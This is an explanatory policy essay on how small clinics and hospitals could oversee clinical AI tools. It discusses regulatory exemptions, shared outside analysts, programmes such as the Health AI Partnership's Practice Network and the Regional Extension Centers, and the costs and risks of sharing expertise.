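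Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Enforcement may start later. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that the state could not enforce the law until 14 days after a court ruled on xAI's request to block it, and that xAI would not file that request until the state had finished its detailed rules.

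The main argument for exemptions is that an audit takes about as much work for a small deployer as for a large one. Stanford's audits took about 58 hours per model, which is about two seconds of expert time per visit over 100,000 patient visits, but nearly two minutes per visit at a hospital with 2,000. Without an exemption, a small deployer that cannot spare the time may produce paperwork that protects nobody, such as the organisational charts that IAPP describes, or give up a tool that was helping people.

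Exempting small deployers shifts risk to the people they serve. A patient in rural Arizona may have only one clinic within reach, and a wrong dose does as much harm there as in a large hospital. Exemptions by size can also cover most of a sector. For example, an exemption for hospitals with fewer than 100 beds would free nearly two-thirds of US hospitals from the full duty. The number of employees is also a poor measure of possible harm, since a recruitment agency with ten staff can run thousands of applicants through one faulty system.

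Lawmakers can instead make the duty easier for small organisations to meet. The EU's 2026 amendments let small suppliers use simplified technical documents, and authorities must consider a small firm's finances when they set penalties. Small deployers must still comply with Article 26, but they get help. Some deployers must assess how a system affects people's rights, and the EU's AI Office has to provide a questionnaire for this, "including through an automated tool". The Commission must also pay particular attention to small firms and local public authorities in its guidance on Article 26.

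Another option, widely supported in NHS England's focus groups, is to vary the duty with the risk of the system instead of the size of the deployer. An appointment reminder would then need little checking and a sepsis model would need a lot, whatever the size of the organisation using them. But somebody has to classify each system, and IAPP reports that few teams have a written decision on whether theirs is high-risk.

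An exemption does the least damage when it covers only work that somebody else has taken on. A small hospital hardly needs its own duty to audit a sepsis model if the supplier must test the model on that hospital's patients and publish the results. Without a statistician, the hospital can still keep an inventory, name a person who may switch the model off, and tell patients when something goes wrong. Exempting the hospital while also dropping the supplier's duty to disclose would be the worst combination, because nobody would then have to find out whether the model works there.

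## Sharing experts between organisations

A small hospital that cannot audit its own sepsis model could help pay for an expert who audits the same model at twenty hospitals. The hospital would still run the monitoring software and decide whether to switch the model off, but the outside expert would interpret the results. Parker, Economou and Silcox, in *AI Governance in Health Systems*, describe large health systems that already divide the work this way among their own sites. A central team assesses each tool and makes detailed recommendations, and local leaders decide whether to use it. Shared expertise may help explain why hospitals in larger systems evaluate their models much more often than independent hospitals do, though hospitals in larger systems usually have more money too.

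### From local alert to local decision

Suppose a rural clinic shares an analyst with 19 other clinics and uses AI to screen photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness.

1. Local alert. The clinic's dashboard shows that the software could not grade 19% of last month's photographs, up from 6%.
2. Local context. The clinic's named contact, a nurse, reports that the usual photographer has been on leave and that the camera is now in a brighter room.
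3. Comparison. The analyst sees no rise at other clinics with the same software, so a faulty update is unlikely. The failures began on the day the camera moved, a week before the photographer's leave.
4. Advice. The analyst suggests darkening the room and, until the rate falls, sending every patient without a usable photograph to an optometrist.
5. Local decision. The medical director accepts the advice, or pauses the screening if the optometrist has no appointments.
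6. Follow-up. The analyst checks next month's rate and adds the cause to a log that all twenty clinics can read.

The nurse could not have ruled out a faulty update alone, and the analyst would not have known about the brighter room.

In *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*, Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) recommend a core team that covers project management, IT and analytics, and includes a clinical champion and a senior sponsor who controls money and staff. Some of these people can come from outside the clinic. Analytics is the obvious role to share, but an outsider would make a poor clinical champion, because the champion has to know how colleagues work and win them over.

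Someone at the clinic must also have the authority to stop the tool. Parker and colleagues found that in some health systems this authority lay with whoever paid for the tool, and in others with a central committee or the executives. Any of these arrangements can work if the analyst knows who to call. Unclear authority is dangerous, and may have contributed to the Target breach. A clinic could name a deputy and agree in advance that the analyst may pause a tool if nobody answers an urgent warning within a working day. That rule would suit an AI scribe, because doctors can type their notes instead, but pausing a sepsis model could put patients at risk.

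### The Practice Network

The Health AI Partnership, which has more than 35 member organisations and partners, tried a version of this arrangement through its Practice Network, the programme that supported North Country. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *DIHI Impact Report* (2026) describes the first round, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. Five safety-net providers took part: four federally funded health centres and one community hospital. Each wanted to adopt a kind of tool it had not adopted before. The tools included scribes, a sepsis model, a model that predicts missed appointments and software that screens for diabetic retinopathy.

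The partnership coordinated the work and wrote each site a plan that ran from buying the tool to monitoring it. Ten other organisations, including experienced health systems, an international law firm and an electronic health record vendor, gave advice. Sites got individual mentoring, online office hours and meetings with one another. They had struggled to interpret suppliers' figures, so mentors helped them choose measures, collect baseline data and plan their monitoring. The sites also set up AI governance teams, which most had lacked.

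By the end, three of the five had piloted their tools and the other two were preparing to. In surveys, organisational knowledge of AI rose by 53%, and 89% of "Spoke teams" rated their knowledge as medium or high. The 89% presumably refers to individual people, since there were only five teams. These are the programme's own results, and people who have just spent a year with a mentor may overrate what they know. Neither figure measures whether a site could notice a failing tool. Gulamali and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that an independent evaluation was under way but had no findings to share yet.

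The programme was also more like a course than a monitoring service. Mentors spent a year teaching staff to oversee their tools, whereas the analyst in the retinopathy example would keep monitoring. Teaching costs less over time, but a site loses the knowledge when people leave, as North Country's compliance director did. A small site probably needs both training for its contact and a continuing service for the statistics.

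Charitable money paid for the first round, which covered only five sites. Gulamali and colleagues count 1,500 community health centres and 6,200 hospitals in the United States. In July 2026 the partnership was still working on future rounds, including one in California. Volunteers are unlikely to fill the gap. Health systems told Parker and colleagues that AI governance cannot keep relying on volunteer effort.

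### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Outside experts can test a model at hospitals other than their own. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested Duke's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, on records from the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The records covered 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, so the model ranked patients well at every one.

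The team concluded that performance varied little between sites. That is true of the AUROC but less true of the team's other measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV as the alert threshold falls from strict to lenient. This area ranged from 0.177 to 0.252, so the best site's figure was about 40% higher than the worst's. The difference may simply reflect how common sepsis was at each site, but it would affect how many false alerts the nurses saw.

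The study tested the model's accuracy on past visits, not oversight of the model in use. It also used far more data than most small sites could supply. A hospital with 2,000 visits a year would take a century to record as many. The analysts were not disinterested either, because Duke's own team helped lead the work and Duke has licensed the model to a company, Cohere Med.

The effort behind the study is more relevant to sharing experts than its scores. Duke's institute says the study took months of collaboration, data preparation and fitting the model to local routines. It estimates that the AI itself accounts for only about 15% of what makes a deployment succeed, and that the rest depends on understanding people, data and processes. This estimate is an impression from experience, but if it is roughly right, an expert who moves to a new hospital has to redo much of the work.

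Better software could reduce that work. Duke and the University of Wisconsin have used Epic's validation suite to test Epic's readmission model at both institutions and presented the results at a conference. Duke's institute says the study showed that hospitals with few resources could do the same, but neither test site was such a hospital.

### Regional Extension Centers

The United States has tried sharing experts on a national scale to help doctors adopt electronic health records. In 2009 Congress offered them money to do so, and the government then set up Regional Extension Centers to help those least able to make the switch. According to *“Meaningful use” of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories*, the centres had $677 million and concentrated on primary care, especially practices with fewer than ten clinicians. They aimed to help 100,000 providers, which works out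 to about $6,800 each.

The government-commissioned *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (American Institutes for Research, 2016) describes how sixty organisations ran the centres. Staff typically contacted a practice at least every two weeks, often visited in person, and helped with choosing software, redesigning routines and protecting privacy. Some led practices through each step, while others gave them materials to use independently. Rural centres hired local residents, and trusted insiders were the best way to reach practices.

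Gulamali and colleagues report that by 2014, 89% of participants had adopted some or all of an electronic record system, compared with 58% of non-participants. Becker's Hospital Review reports a wider gap in the government's incentive payments, which 68% of participants and 12% of non-participants received. Practices chose whether to join, so some of each gap probably arose because keener practices were more likely to do so.

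A New York study of 3,300 physicians at 600 practices in underserved neighbourhoods suggests that the amount of help matters. Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians who used electronic records with little or no support saw no improvement in the quality of care. Those who had at least eight visits from support staff saw greater improvement in areas such as breast cancer screening. Practices that accept eight visits may be unusually motivated, but the result is still a reason not to expect much from a helpline and a folder of templates.

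The centres had two problems that a shared AI analyst would probably also have. The first was that many suppliers ignored their attempts to build formal relationships, and the evaluators found no clear best way to deal with poor software and bad business practices. Even with federal backing, the centres could not get many suppliers to cooperate, so an analyst who serves twenty clinics will need a contractual right to data from the suppliers.

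The other problem was money. Most centres charged nothing because they thought practices would not or could not pay. Federal funding ended in 2014, according to Fierce Healthcare's *RECs had 'positive impact' on EHR adoption, MU*. Most centres hoped to continue, but they worried about finding revenue, and those that had already shrunk worried about keeping enough staff. The end of funding did less harm than it might have, because a practice that has adopted a record system has finished the hardest part. But a clinic's AI tools can fail in any year, so if a monitoring service closes after four years, the clinic is again left without monitoring.

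### Security analysts for hire

Small companies already buy shared expert judgement in cybersecurity. Wendy Nather, a security researcher, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of resources below which an organisation cannot protect itself properly. Organisations below that line lack money, expertise and the influence to make suppliers fix faults. Clinics in the Practice Network similarly reported that they had little power to negotiate with AI vendors.

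Managed detection and response is a paid service for organisations in this position. The provider installs software on the client's computers that sends alerts to analysts who serve many clients. If an analyst thinks an attack is real, the provider rings the client or, where the contract allows it, disconnects the affected computer at once. Sharing analysts makes sense because attackers work at night, and keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness.

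It is harder to know how much these services reduce losses. Providers and insurers have the most data, but providers sell the service and insurers see only the firms they cover. Firms that buy the service may also differ from those that don't. Suppose an attack costs a firm $50,000 with good backups and $250,000 without them. If 80% of firms with the service have good backups, compared with 30% of other firms, the average loss is $90,000 with the service and $190,000 without it, even if the service does nothing. Claims about faster detection have a similar weakness, because average detection times leave out undetected attacks. An insurer could run a much better test by offering the service to a random half of its small clients and comparing the two groups' losses.

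Even good results would only partly carry over to AI oversight. Criminals use the same methods against many companies, so an analyst who has seen an attack at one client can recognise it at the next. Changes that affect an AI tool, such as brighter room lighting or a new note template, can be specific to one clinic. On the other hand, AI monitoring rarely needs a night shift, because software can check for outages and most other measures change slowly enough to be reviewed in the morning.

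### The cost of a shared analyst

Suppose an analyst costs $150,000 a year, including benefits and equipment. This is an assumed round number, and the analyst costs below scale with it. A health centre with revenue of $10 million and the average net margin of 1.6% has $160,000 left over each year, so hiring its own analyst would use up nearly all of it. One-twentieth of an analyst's time would cost $7,500. If the centre's contact also spends two hours a week on the arrangement, at $50 an hour, that adds about $5,000 a year, for a total of about $12,500.

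Twenty clinics may be too many for one analyst, however. An analyst who works 1,800 hours a year could give each clinic 90 hours. Checking a clinic's five tools once a year takes 290 hours at the rate of Stanford's audits. The less frequent testing schedule described earlier would also produce about 14 false alarms a year. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, the clinic needs 304 hours in total.

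Sharing can still work if the analyst does part of each audit once for everybody. If *s* is the share of audit work that all the clinics can reuse and *N* is the number of clinics, all with the same five tools, the analyst needs

290*s* + *N* × [290(1 − *s*) + 14] hours a year.

| Share of audit work that clinics can reuse | Clinics one analyst can serve | Analyst's cost per clinic |
|---|---|---|
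| None | 5 | $30,000 |
| Half | 10 | $15,000 |
| Three-quarters | 18 | $8,300 |
| Nine-tenths | 35 | $4,300 |

Sharing an analyst saves money even in the first row, because one clinic needs only about a sixth of an analyst. To serve twenty clinics, though, the analyst must reuse about 78% of the audit work. Nobody seems to have measured how much can actually be reused. If only 15% were reusable, one analyst could serve six clinics at $25,000 each.

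Clinics can reuse more of an analyst's work if they choose the same tools and record system. In 2024, CHCF, a California health foundation, held discussions with 45 leaders of safety-net organisations, who considered buying AI as a group. Katie Heidorn, the foundation's director of state health policy, said that bulk discounts would not remove the need for staff, whom few of the organisations could afford. But if a group buys identical tools, each member needs less of an analyst's time, and that saving may be worth more than the discount.

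Some groups already exist. OCHIN, a health technology non-profit, serves more than 300 independent organisations, including a third of the country's federally qualified health centres, according to *AI in Safety Net Facilities* (Stoll, 2025). Such an organisation would not have to recruit its first twenty clinics one by one. At 18 centres per analyst, all 1,500 US community health centres would need about 83 analysts, costing $12.5 million a year. Many centres run several clinics and would need more of an analyst's time, but even several times that sum would be small compared with the $677 million for the extension centres.

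### Distance, overload and dependence

An outside analyst knows less about a clinic than its own staff do, and outside security providers have the same problem with their clients. The dated list of changes suggested earlier would narrow this gap, and an early visit would let the analyst see how people use the tool in practice, but the gap never closes entirely. Even Duke's own team adapts the workflow for its patient-deterioration model at each Duke hospital.

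A more serious risk is that the provider takes on too many clients. If each clinic's dashboard produced ten false alarms a month instead of 14 a year, twenty clinics would generate 2,400 hours of alarm work a year at an hour each, and the analyst would have no time for audits. The analyst would probably close alarms unread, as an overworked office manager would. Clinics should ask how many sites each analyst covers and how long a typical alarm waits, and put a limit on both in the contract. They also need to know who takes over when the analyst is ill or resigns. Sharing two analysts among forty clinics would be safer than sharing one among twenty, and would cost each clinic the same.

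Clinics may also come to trust the shared expert as blindly as they once trusted the supplier, and one expert's mistake can then reach every client. Independent experts are hard to find because the people who know most about AI in small clinics often have something to sell them. The Practice Network's advisers included an EHR vendor, and two of its five sites were adopting products developed by EHR vendors. Mark Sendak, who proposed a national network of this kind to the US Senate, has since left Duke's institute to run Vega Health, which aims to sell AI tools from Duke and elsewhere to community and rural hospitals. A clinic can still use advice from people with such interests, but it should ask them to list those interests in writing and get a second opinion on any product they profit from.

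The clinic can also test its analyst much as it would test an AI reviewer. Once or twice a year, it could send the analyst a copy of last month's data with a known fault, such as a missing laboratory code, and see whether and how quickly the analyst finds it. Clinics that share an analyst could split the cost of having someone from another network re-examine twenty closed alarms. Either check could reveal that the analyst has stopped examining the data, and the clinic doesn't need a statistician on staff to use them.
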